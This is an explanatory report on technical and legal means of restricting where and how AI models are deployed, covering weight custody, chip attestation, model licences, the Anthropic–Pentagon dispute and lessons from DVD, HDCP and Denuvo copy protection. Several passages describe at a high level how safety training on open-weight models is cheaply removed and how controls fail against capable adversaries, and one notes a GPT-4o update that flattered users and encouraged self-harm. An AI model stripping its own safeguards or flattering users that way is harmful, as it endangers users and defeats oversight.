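# Technical enforcement of limits on where and how an AI model is deployed

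## What is being restricted, and what enforcement means

A deployment restriction is a rule about who may run an AI model, where, on what hardware and for what purpose. Developers set these rules to protect an expensive product and to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Governments set them mainly for national security. Some rules are enforced technically, for example by a server that rejects a request or a chip that decrypts a file only on an approved machine. Others rely on contract and law alone, so a breach has consequences only if someone discovers it and a court can reach the person responsible. Whether a rule can be enforced technically depends mostly on who holds the model.

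### Weights, inference and access

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units affect one another, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network does its task well. During inference, a computer uses the finished weights to calculate an output from an input, such as a typed question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as first author, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer ends up with a set of files containing the weights. Anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent.

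The same review sorts the ways developers share models into seven grades, from keeping a model for the company's own use to releasing weights, data and code without conditions. For enforcement, the distinction that matters is between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on machines that its developer or a partner controls. Users reach it over a network, through a chat page or an interface that lets other software send requests, and they receive answers but not the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, though they may come with a licence that limits their use.

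*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes models that people could download but run only with the owner's permission. It describes the choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights as a dilemma. Hosting leaves the developer in control, but a hospital or bank must then send its confidential data to someone else's computers. Open weights let the hospital or bank keep that data on its own computers, but the developer gives up control over what anyone does with the model.

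The most capable open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to a British government institute's estimate reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that gap holds, a restriction that binds only hosted models limits access to a given level of hacking capability for less than a year.

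### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction by place limits the countries in which a model may run or from which people may use it. For example, the US Commerce Department put export limits on two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted them at the end of June 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A restriction by hardware limits which machines may be used, or how. Nvidia's terms of service, for instance, do not allow customers to link its gaming chips for AI training, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*) note that some customers have bought the chips in large numbers and linked them anyway.

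Restrictions by user limit which people or organisations may use a model. Google's cloud service, for example, requires customers to complete a consent procedure before using certain advanced models, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models. Restrictions by purpose forbid particular uses, as the OpenRAIL family of model licences does. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenRAIL as a typical case of control by policy.

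Some of these kinds of restriction are harder for a machine to check than others. A computer's location and the make of its chips are physical facts that an instrument can in principle measure. Identity checks rely on documents, which people can forge or lend. Purpose is the hardest to check, because the same answer about a software flaw can help an engineer repair it or an attacker exploit it. A filter can block a topic, but it cannot determine why someone is asking about it. Rules often combine several kinds of restriction. An export rule, for example, may name both countries and companies, and each part then needs its own means of enforcement.

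### Who holds the weights

Three custody situations decide what technology can do.

Limits are easiest to enforce when the developer runs the model. Every request then passes through the developer's machines, so it can identify customers, watch for misuse, repair faults and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell services with such controls built in, including limits on customers, the region of processing and the volume of use.

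In the middle case, the model runs on machines that belong to a cloud company or a customer. Anthropic's models are available through Google's cloud, and OpenAI's through Amazon's and Microsoft's. To users, these are still hosted models, but the weights sit on a computer that another company owns and could open. The same is true when a bank runs a model in its own building, or when a carmaker ships one inside a vehicle. The developer has to rely on a contract with the operator, or on hardware that hides the weights from the operator.

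In the last situation, the weights are public. Casper and colleagues describe safety filters supplied with such a model as trivial for its users to disable, and no one can monitor its use from a central point. The developer also cannot recall the model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not reverse that release the way it had reversed the GPT-4o update. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

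Building the restriction into the download does not help much either. Cheng and colleagues conclude that if a model is wrapped in a simple permission check, a user who has the whole program can remove the check and keep the model. Limits trained into the weights last a little longer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Ansari concludes more generally that a control survives if it sits somewhere the attacker does not reach. For example, retraining a copy of the model does not reverse an account suspension, but suspension does not work against someone who runs the copy at home, because they do not need an account.

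A closed model's weights can become public, and nobody can then recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed cases of weight theft as of December 2025. But Clifford and colleagues cite a leak of a Llama model's weights, which Meta had given only to people who had signed its terms.

### Files and chips

Weights are hard to control because they are files. If a company ships a thousand AI chips to a data centre and an inspector later counts 990, the inspector knows that ten are missing. But if an employee copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was, so no count will show a loss. The copy costs almost nothing to make and works exactly as well. Even if the police recover the copy, they learn nothing about how many others exist.

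O'Gara and colleagues observe that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas hardware is physical and excludable, meaning that one party's possession of a chip keeps it from everyone else. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, and a handful of companies dominate their design and manufacture. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance should move towards hardware because model weights are more like encryption software than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

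That argument has limits. Smugglers do divert chips, on a large scale by some accounts. A chip in a permitted location can also run a prohibited model, because a processor will run any weights its owner loads. Many technical proposals therefore try to tie the weights to a particular chip, so that the file is useless without it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the company Taalas permanently etches a single model into each chip it makes. Copies of such a model can be counted by counting the chips, although whoever prepared the chip design must still have had the weights as a file.

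### How a chip can vouch for itself

A file can be tied to a chip using the chip's root of trust, which is a secret key and a minimal piece of code built into the chip that the chip's other security checks depend on. An attacker who reads out the key can impersonate the chip, so checks that rely on the key can no longer be trusted.

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. A remote party can check the signature against a register of known chips before sending the machine anything secret.

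A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Cloud companies use these environments to run customers' programs without seeing the customers' data.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) lists examples of this technology already used in everyday devices, including Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX. But engineers designed most chip security to protect a device's user from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues stress that in enforcement the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip and unlimited time. They judge that existing trusted execution environments do not have enough physical protection against that threat.

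### Prevention, detection and cost-raising

Enforcement can make a breach impossible, detectable, or more expensive. O'Gara and colleagues use matching terms for physical attacks on chips. A tamper-proof chip withstands every relevant attacker, a tamper-evident one lets an inspector see that somebody has interfered with it, and a tamper-resistant one makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all.

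One definition of "tamper-proof" depends on the abilities and budget of the relevant attackers. A lock that prevents tampering by a curious customer may only make it harder for an intelligence agency.

Detecting a violation is only as useful as the response that follows. A broken seal on a chip is useful if an inspector visits and the owner stands to lose something. Detection is less useful for model weights, because copies may be out of reach by the time anyone notices a leak. Discovering the leak can support a lawsuit, but it won't make the weights secret again.

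How much it helps to raise the cost of an attack depends on the attacker's alternatives. Clifford and colleagues describe methods that make a model slow, inaccurate or useless on unapproved hardware. They say the methods are meant to deter attackers, that none provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. A lock that costs $100,000 to break will stop a company that could download a nearly equal model for free, but not one for which the locked model is worth millions and has no substitute.

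Mechanisms also differ in how close they are to actual use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a range from cloud companies closing customers' accounts, which they already do, to enforcement built into chips, which is still largely theoretical.

### The adversaries

Four kinds of adversary are enough to test most mechanisms:

- An ordinary user has little money and no special equipment, and either reaches the model over a network or downloads it.
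- A reseller obtains accounts or chips by apparently lawful means and passes them on to people whom the rule excludes. The business depends on volume and on staying unnoticed.
- A company has engineers and perhaps its own data centre, but it also has assets and a reputation that a court case could damage.
- A state can pay for laboratory work on chips, run its own computing centres and ignore foreign courts.

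An attacker's willingness to be caught matters as much as its budget. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and strongly fear discovery, through those who spend a good deal but still want to stay hidden, to those who spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. Resellers and companies will usually fall in the middle, so the risk of detection deters them, though it does almost nothing to deter a state that has decided to act openly.

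Ansari's survey rates twenty mechanisms for controlling the use of models. It finds thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, it rates none adequate and seventeen plainly inadequate, chiefly because such a state uses its own machines, outside the platforms where the controls operate. The ratings are expert judgements, not the results of trial attacks, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The steep fall is easier to believe because it follows from who controls the machines.

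### One rule in three situations

Suppose a law says that a certain model may run only in country X.

If the developer runs the model, it complies by loading the weights only onto machines in X. Customers abroad cannot move the weights, so this prevents users and resellers from running the model elsewhere. People outside X can still send questions to those machines, and the law allows it because the model still runs in X. To exclude them, the legislature must add a restriction on users, which the developer must enforce by checking accounts and network addresses. The arrangement also doesn't stop the developer from loading the weights elsewhere, so a regulator who doubts the developer's word must inspect the data centre or find some technical proof of what runs there.

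Suppose a bank in X runs the model in its own building. If the weights are ordinary files, an employee can copy them to a computer in country Y, and only the contract forbids it. The developer could instead deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to chips that attest that they are running approved software. To use a stolen file, a thief would then have to extract a secret from an approved chip or take the chip too. Taking the chip may well work, because attestation verifies what a chip is and what it is running but not where it is, so enforcing the rule also requires a separate location check. With both attestation and a location check, a breach becomes expensive for a company and risky for a reseller, but a state with a good laboratory may still manage it.

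If the weights are public, there is almost no technical way to enforce the rule. A licence can forbid use outside X, but it binds only people a court can reach. A download site can refuse visitors from other countries, but one person in X can get around the block by passing the file on. If the accompanying software includes a location test, users can delete it. Governments can still use export rules to limit which chips reach Y, but this hinders every use of those chips, not just this model, and it doesn't stop people from running a model small enough for an ordinary computer.

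## Licences and contracts with nothing technical behind them

Developers who publish a model's weights usually attach a licence that permits use on certain conditions. Nothing in the files checks whether users obey it. If someone breaks the terms, the developer can go to court or ask a website to take down the copy, but otherwise it relies on people to comply voluntarily. Customers of hosted models accept similar terms, but the developer can also close their accounts.

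### What the licences forbid

Conventional open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) add a list of forbidden uses. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes the terms of OpenRAIL, the best-known type of RAIL licence. Users lose their permission if, for example, they try to predict criminality with the model, predict people's health in order to price insurance, or produce realistic pictures of people or events without disclosing that the pictures are synthetic.

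These licences spread quickly, from 0.54 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in September 2022 to 9.81 per cent four months later. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) puts the share of RAIL licences at 12.1 per cent, against 61.5 per cent for conventional open-source licences, and lists models from Meta, Google and DeepSeek among those with RAIL-type terms.

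Many developers write their own licence terms. The licence for Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, forbids harming "minors and/or living beings in any way", and the licence for the Chinese model Baichuan 2 requires users to obey Chinese law. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ends if the user trains another model with Llama 2 or brings a copyright claim against Meta over Llama.

Meta has also used its terms to restrict models by place. The terms for Llama 3.2, which it published in September 2024, withhold the rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals who live in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The terms for Llama 4 do the same. People in the EU may still use products that others have built with these models. The weights contain no location test, so a company based in Lyon that obtains the files can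 run them, though it has no licence to do so.

### How the terms are supposed to bind

A developer can try to enforce a licence through copyright or contract. Copying a protected work without permission infringes copyright, and the licence gives permission only to people who keep its conditions. An advantage of copyright is that the developer can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including people it has never dealt with. US courts have enforced open-source software licences in this way. But they allow a copyright suit only over conditions tied to the copyright, and may treat a ban on a particular use as an ordinary contractual promise.

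Contract law covers such promises, provided that the user agreed to them. Courts are more likely to find an agreement when the user clicked to accept the terms than when a website only posted them. Hugging Face therefore lets developers require users to click to accept the terms and give contact details before downloading a model. For Llama 2, it worked with Meta to admit only people whose email addresses were on an approved list. Gorwa and Veale point out that the site does not verify the contact details. Anyone who downloads the files can also pass them on.

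Developers often require anyone who shares a model to pass on its terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, obliges users to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. The restrictions reach later recipients only if everyone in the chain passes them on.

### How often the terms survive reuse

People on Hugging Face often adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found that adapted models tend to have looser licences than the originals. In some cases the original had a Creative Commons licence that bans commercial use, but the model adapted from it had the MIT licence, which allows anyone to sell it.

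More terms are lost when programmers build models into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced 6,999 popular models into 136,375 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They compared the model's licence with the project's for 362,424 links between the two, and judged that 35.5 per cent of the links broke the model's terms. Projects were least likely to keep licences written specially for machine learning, which often ban particular uses. They kept these licences in only 0.4 per cent of cases, and in nearly all the other cases the project carried a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything if they credit the author.

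The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on a legal judgement. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must repeat a model's use restrictions even if its own code has a different licence. When they instead applied the rules of an EU licensing tool, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent, and under an earlier research team's rules it was 1.1 per cent. They reasonably argue that the older rules overlook terms peculiar to AI. But they identified users of a model by looking for code that loads it by name, and many such programs probably fetch the weights from Hugging Face without redistributing them, so these programs may not have to reproduce the licence. The 0.4 per cent figure is better evidence for the more modest claim that a person who finds one of these applications will rarely find a licence file that mentions the model's forbidden uses.

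Developers also neglect the much easier terms of permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence text and a credit to the author. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later audit from the same university, followed 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Of 4,077 models with permissive labels, 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Where a model did carry a proper notice, only 5.75 per cent of applications kept it. Earlier research on three established software libraries found incomplete licences in about 7 to 15 per cent of packages. Carelessness probably explains more of this than defiance, since nobody gains anything by leaving out a page of standard text.

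None of these audits measured whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, because such use leaves little trace in public code. The evidence for it comes from individual cases. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company said the army had no authorisation. But Meta could not recall the model, and the case became known only because the researchers had published papers about their work.

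### Doubts about enforcement in court

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of these terms would fail in a US court. First, they doubt that anyone owns a copyright in model weights. US copyright protects the work of human authors. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. For a similar reason, the US Copyright Office refuses to register pictures generated from a written prompt, which it compares to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look much like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

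Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which courts protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that few people can read. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, they argue, whereas the weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but most developers collect whatever they can find and filter it automatically, which involves little creativity. A company that told a court its model contained a protected collection would also help the authors who are suing AI companies for storing their books. The software that runs the weights may well qualify for copyright, but users can replace it with another program.

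If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only the parties. Suppose a student accepts a licence, downloads the weights and uploads them elsewhere without the terms. A company that downloads the second copy hasn't agreed to the licence. The developer might sue the student, who probably has little money. Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI, an image-model company, offered one of its own models on a Hugging Face page that didn't link to any terms.

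A claim against someone who did agree to the terms may also fail, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. US appeals courts disagree about when a contract claim falls into that category. Terms that forbid customers to train competing models on a model's answers seem most likely to be overridden. Bans on impersonating people or writing malicious code, which matter most for safety, are more likely to survive because they protect something other than control over copying, but they bind only users who accepted them.

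Other statutes add little. The main US anti-hacking law punishes people who access computers or files without permission, so it does not cover someone who removes the safety training from weights they already have. The Copyright Office also does not regard bypassing a model's safeguards as unlawful circumvention of copy protection.

Developers also have reasons not to sue. Some probably trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so a court victory for terms of use could strengthen those websites' claims against them. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued over responsible-use terms, although people were openly using image models to make sexual pictures of real individuals. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued over such pictures. Without lawsuits by developers, Henderson and Lemley's argument is also untested,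 and they present it as a prediction about what courts would do.

### What licences still achieve

A licence that may not be enforceable can still influence a large company. As Henderson and Lemley acknowledge, such a company may comply to avoid a long and costly lawsuit, even one it would probably win. It also has lawyers who read licences and a head office that is easy to find. Meta's EU clause probably works best against such firms. A carmaker in Munich will hesitate to build a product on a model it has no right to use, but a hobbyist there with a gaming computer has little reason to care.

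Researchers also learn from licences what their colleagues consider acceptable, which is partly why Hugging Face promotes OpenRAIL. Henderson and Lemley agree that researchers take such terms seriously but think this can do harm. The Llama 3.2 terms forbid users to remove safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research, so they may deter conscientious researchers from testing the model without stopping abusers.

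Legislatures can give a licence more force. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a contract term obliging licensees to preserve a model's ability to put a hidden label in its output. A developer that learns of a breach has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley expect little compliance. But the duty to stop comes from the statute, so it should not depend on whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights.

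Licences are perhaps most useful to the websites that host models. Hugging Face's rules let it restrict any upload that violates an applicable licence, so it can act without waiting for a court. Websites can use licences to remove political satire as well as dangerous models. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibited political and religious activities. Hugging Face later said the removal request came from the rights holder, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure lay behind it. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently declined to remove the projects worldwide.

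A website's operators can also see only what people upload to it. They can compare a model's description with the licence, but they cannot tell whether an insurer is running a downloaded copy to set prices. If someone uploads a model under a new name, the operators first have to establish where it came from, perhaps with a technical fingerprint. Stricter rules can also prompt people to save copies. When Civitai, a site for image models, tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading models of celebrities before they disappeared. Meta sent takedown notices for unofficial copies of the first Llama model, then gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

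### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract with a single large customer avoids many of these problems, because both sides have agreed to the terms and can afford to litigate. But the customer may refuse the terms. Anthropic's contracts with the US Defense Department banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

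The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), all federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products, and defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The government acted under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation before it, calling the government's supporting record "slim". It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

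The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other designation. It had already refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed one company's financial loss against court interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems, whether the department or its contractors put it there, posed the kind of national-security risk the statute covers.

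On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

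The disputed restrictions were contractual, but the dispute is also relevant to technical ones. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, sided with the government and argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. A supplier that can block a request or switch off a model has more control than one that can only sue afterwards, so a customer with this worry has even more reason to reject technical enforcement. The department could remove most of the supplier's influence by running unlocked weights on its own machines, but Anthropic would then have no technical means of enforcing the contract.

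## What copy protection for films, games and graphics cards achieved

Film studios and game publishers have spent decades trying to enforce licence terms on machines their customers own. Their technology, digital rights management (DRM), faces much the same difficulty as a lock on AI weights that run in a customer's building. Attackers broke most DRM locks, some within days, but several made money for their owners anyway.

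### The customer has the key

In ordinary encryption, the sender and recipient trust each other and the adversary is an outsider without the key, but in copy protection the adversary is the customer. A DVD holds a scrambled film, and the customer's player contains the key. The player has to unscramble the film to show it, so an unprotected copy exists, at least briefly, inside a machine the customer owns. The studio can only make the key and the unscrambled copy hard to reach.

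*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, sets out what a DRM system has to do. It must stop customers from removing the encryption and passing the file on, and from cloning the playback system onto another machine. It must also enforce the licence, which might allow a film to play only once, and stop customers from separating the licence from the film.

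Biddle and colleagues thought it easier to protect a program than a film. A program can check that it is on the right machine, so its maker only has to prevent tampering. Even so, when Biddle and colleagues wrote, crackers had broken every software protection scheme in use. A film is passive data, so protecting it also depends on keeping a key secret, and the theory of program obfuscation offers no practical general way to hide a key inside software. Model weights are data too, so they are probably also harder to protect than programs.

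### Why one copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues use "darknet" for any means by which people share copied files, from cassettes passed between friends to file-sharing programs. They assume that a few customers will always get a copyable version of anything that sells widely, that people will copy things they want if they can, and that people are linked by fast connections. If so, a lock stops working for everyone once a single expert removes it, because that expert can supply millions of people who have no technical skill.

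The tools for removing locks spread in the same way. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if knowledge gained from breaking one device also breaks every other device of that type, a property they label "break once, break everywhere". A stronger design makes an attacker break each device separately. Even this does little to protect a film once someone has extracted it from one device, because everyone else can copy the film itself.

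The value of a lock therefore depends partly on how well the darknet works. A darknet needs a supply of new files, a way to send them, storage, a search tool and devices that can play them. Lawyers had the most success against search tools. Napster's users kept the songs on their own computers, but the company ran the central index, and court orders against the index effectively ended the service. Biddle and colleagues conclude that even a weak lock works well if people can share only within small, isolated groups, while a sophisticated lock is useless if copies reach everyone instantly.

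"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) warned that stronger copy protection could reduce sales. A copy-protected song costs money and does less than a pirated one, so the paper advised sellers to compete on price and convenience. Apple removed copy protection from the songs in its iTunes store in 2009.

### Films

The first DVD players went on sale in 1996, with a scrambling system that every licensed player could undo. In 1999 a program that removed the scrambling appeared online. Film studios won a US court order the next year against a magazine that had published it, but by then people had copied the code to websites and newsgroups and printed it on T-shirts. The studios could not change the scrambling without making millions of players useless, so they kept selling discs that the program could unscramble. Biddle and colleagues nevertheless describe the DVD as a success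 beyond the industry's wildest expectations. Customers liked the product, and in 2002 a film was still too large for most of them to download comfortably.

A second system, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), protects video sent over the cable between a player and a screen. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that HDCP encrypts the picture and lets each device check that the other has a licence. Cryptographers had already found weaknesses in the first version in 2001. In September 2010 somebody posted its master key on the web, and Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that the key was real. Intel told reporters that anyone with the key could generate valid keys for new devices. Blocking individual rogue devices no longer helped much, because a pirate could always create another identity.

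Intel responded, according to TechSpot, that several hundred licensed manufacturers would keep using the system and that it could sue anyone who sold a circumvention device. The replacement, version 2, uses standard encryption, but Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) found bugs in that too. The leak may have mattered less to viewers than the DVD break did. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a passage pointing out that a program could unscramble a DVD, whereas exploiting the HDCP key would take custom hardware. The expected threat was therefore black-market manufacturers rather than individuals using downloaded software.

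To play Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films, software on a personal computer had to run its secret computations inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. Academic researchers published several attacks on SGX, and Intel dropped the feature from its mainstream PC processors, starting with the desktop generation launched in 2021. People who bought computers with the new processors could not play discs they had paid for on them. CyberLink, which makes playback software, advised customers to keep their older processors. A developer that ties an AI model to one manufacturer's security feature takes on the same risk, since the manufacturer may drop the feature.

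### Games and the value of delay

Denuvo, an Austrian company that belongs to the security firm Irdeto, sells game publishers software that makes it harder to tamper with a game and remove its copy protection. Crackers usually succeed in removing it eventually. Schneier (2017) noted in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* that one game's Denuvo protection was broken less than a day after the game came out in 2017. Publishers kept buying the product because a game earns much of its money soon after launch, and protection that lasts a few months covers that period.

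The economist William Volckmann estimated what the delay is worth by studying 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers had broken some almost at once and others much later or not at all. He found that a game's price, genre and popularity did not predict when it would be cracked, so he treated the timing as random and compared sales before and after each crack. Because publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, he estimated them from new Steam reviews and the number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

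By these estimates a crack cuts revenue by about 19 per cent in each week that follows. The effect on a game's total revenue depends on when the crack arrives:

| Time of the crack | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | about 20 per cent |
| Six weeks after release | about 5 per cent |
| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero |

The figures in the table come from WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). They fit the weekly estimate if roughly a quarter of a game's revenue comes after the sixth week. Across the whole sample, Denuvo protected a mean of 15 per cent of revenue and a median of 20 per cent, according to the abstract in TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%*. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, since players dislike it and it can cause technical problems.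 TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix remove it some months after launch.

These percentages probably overstate the profit from using Denuvo. Every game in the sample had it, so the study compares cracked games with uncracked ones and leaves out sales lost to players who refuse to buy games with Denuvo. Publishers also pay for the software. The percentages are imprecise as well, because reviews and player counts are a rough substitute for sales. But the main pattern, that an early crack costs publishers far more than a late one, does not depend on the exact numbers.

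Denuvo became much less effective in 2026. Around the end of 2025, crackers developed a new kind of bypass that worked on many games at once. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that by spring a large piracy forum listed every Denuvo game except virtual-reality titles as cracked or bypassed. Crackers defeated the protection on Capcom's *Pragmata* two days before its official launch. Irdeto promised updated protection. If Volckmann's estimates still held, a bypass on release day would cost a publisher about a fifth of its revenue. The actual loss may be smaller, because using the bypass requires switching off some of the computer's own security, which not everyone will do.

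Other players wait for a conventional crack, which carries less risk. In September 2026 Denuvo sued an anonymous person known as voices38 over cracks for 26 games. Van der Sar believes this was the company's first such case in a US court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). Denuvo does not own the games, so it relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that bans bypassing a lock on a copyrighted work and lets anyone harmed by this sue. It asked for damages and, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), an order covering "any past, present, or future video game".

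The court let Denuvo demand account records from three companies. Discord had no name or address to give, Reddit objected, and Valve, which runs Steam, produced records of seven accounts with different billing names and logins from several countries. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that by late November Denuvo still did not know whom it was suing, and new cracks were appearing. The suit had some effect, however. Sobiraj (2026) writes in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that after Irdeto went to court to identify voices38, a second group, DenuvOwO, announced that it was stopping.

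### Checks on the seller's own servers

Copy protection works better when the seller keeps something the customer needs. In an online role-playing game, the company's servers store the characters and work out what happens in the game world, so a copy of the program is of little use on its own. Fans have written replacement servers for some popular games, but this takes much more work than removing a copy-protection check, and the replacements are often incomplete.

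If a game's server only confirms that the customer has paid, everything needed to play is still on the customer's machine, and a cracker can look for a way to make the game run without that confirmation. If the server runs part of the game, the cracker has to rebuild that part. Satellite television falls between the two. Biddle and colleagues describe how broadcasters change the encryption key every few seconds, so a leaked key soon expires. Pirates have to pass on new keys almost continuously, which is harder than sharing one file.

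Console makers combine online accounts with hardware that accepts only approved software, and can exclude modified consoles from online play. In 2026 VGC reported that PlayStation had apparently added a 30-day licence check to newly bought digital games. Such a check limits how long a disconnected machine can keep using a licence, but also makes customers depend on the seller. When Ubisoft switched off the servers for its racing game *The Crew* in 2024, people who had bought the game could no longer play it.

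### Nvidia's limit on mining

The closest precedent for an AI chip that restricts its own use is a graphics card, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060. In early 2021 people were buying up gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people for running large numbers of calculations on their computers. Nvidia wanted the cards to reach gamers, so it designed the RTX 3060 to recognise Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games ran normally. This restricted the card by purpose, and the purpose was unusually easy to check because Ethereum mining is a single, well-known calculation that looks quite different from a game.

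Nvidia enforced its limit on Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060 through the chip, its built-in start-up software and the driver (the program that lets a computer control the card). According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, the company said a "secure handshake" between the three would keep users from removing the limit, and that going back to an older driver would not help.

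The limit lasted about a month, until Nvidia released a test driver containing internal development code that switched the limiter off on some systems. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that many copies were already online. KitGuru reported that a card unlocked by the driver could reach its full mining rate of around 48.5 million calculations a second. The handshake did not stop this, and nobody had to break the cryptography, presumably because the driver really was Nvidia's.

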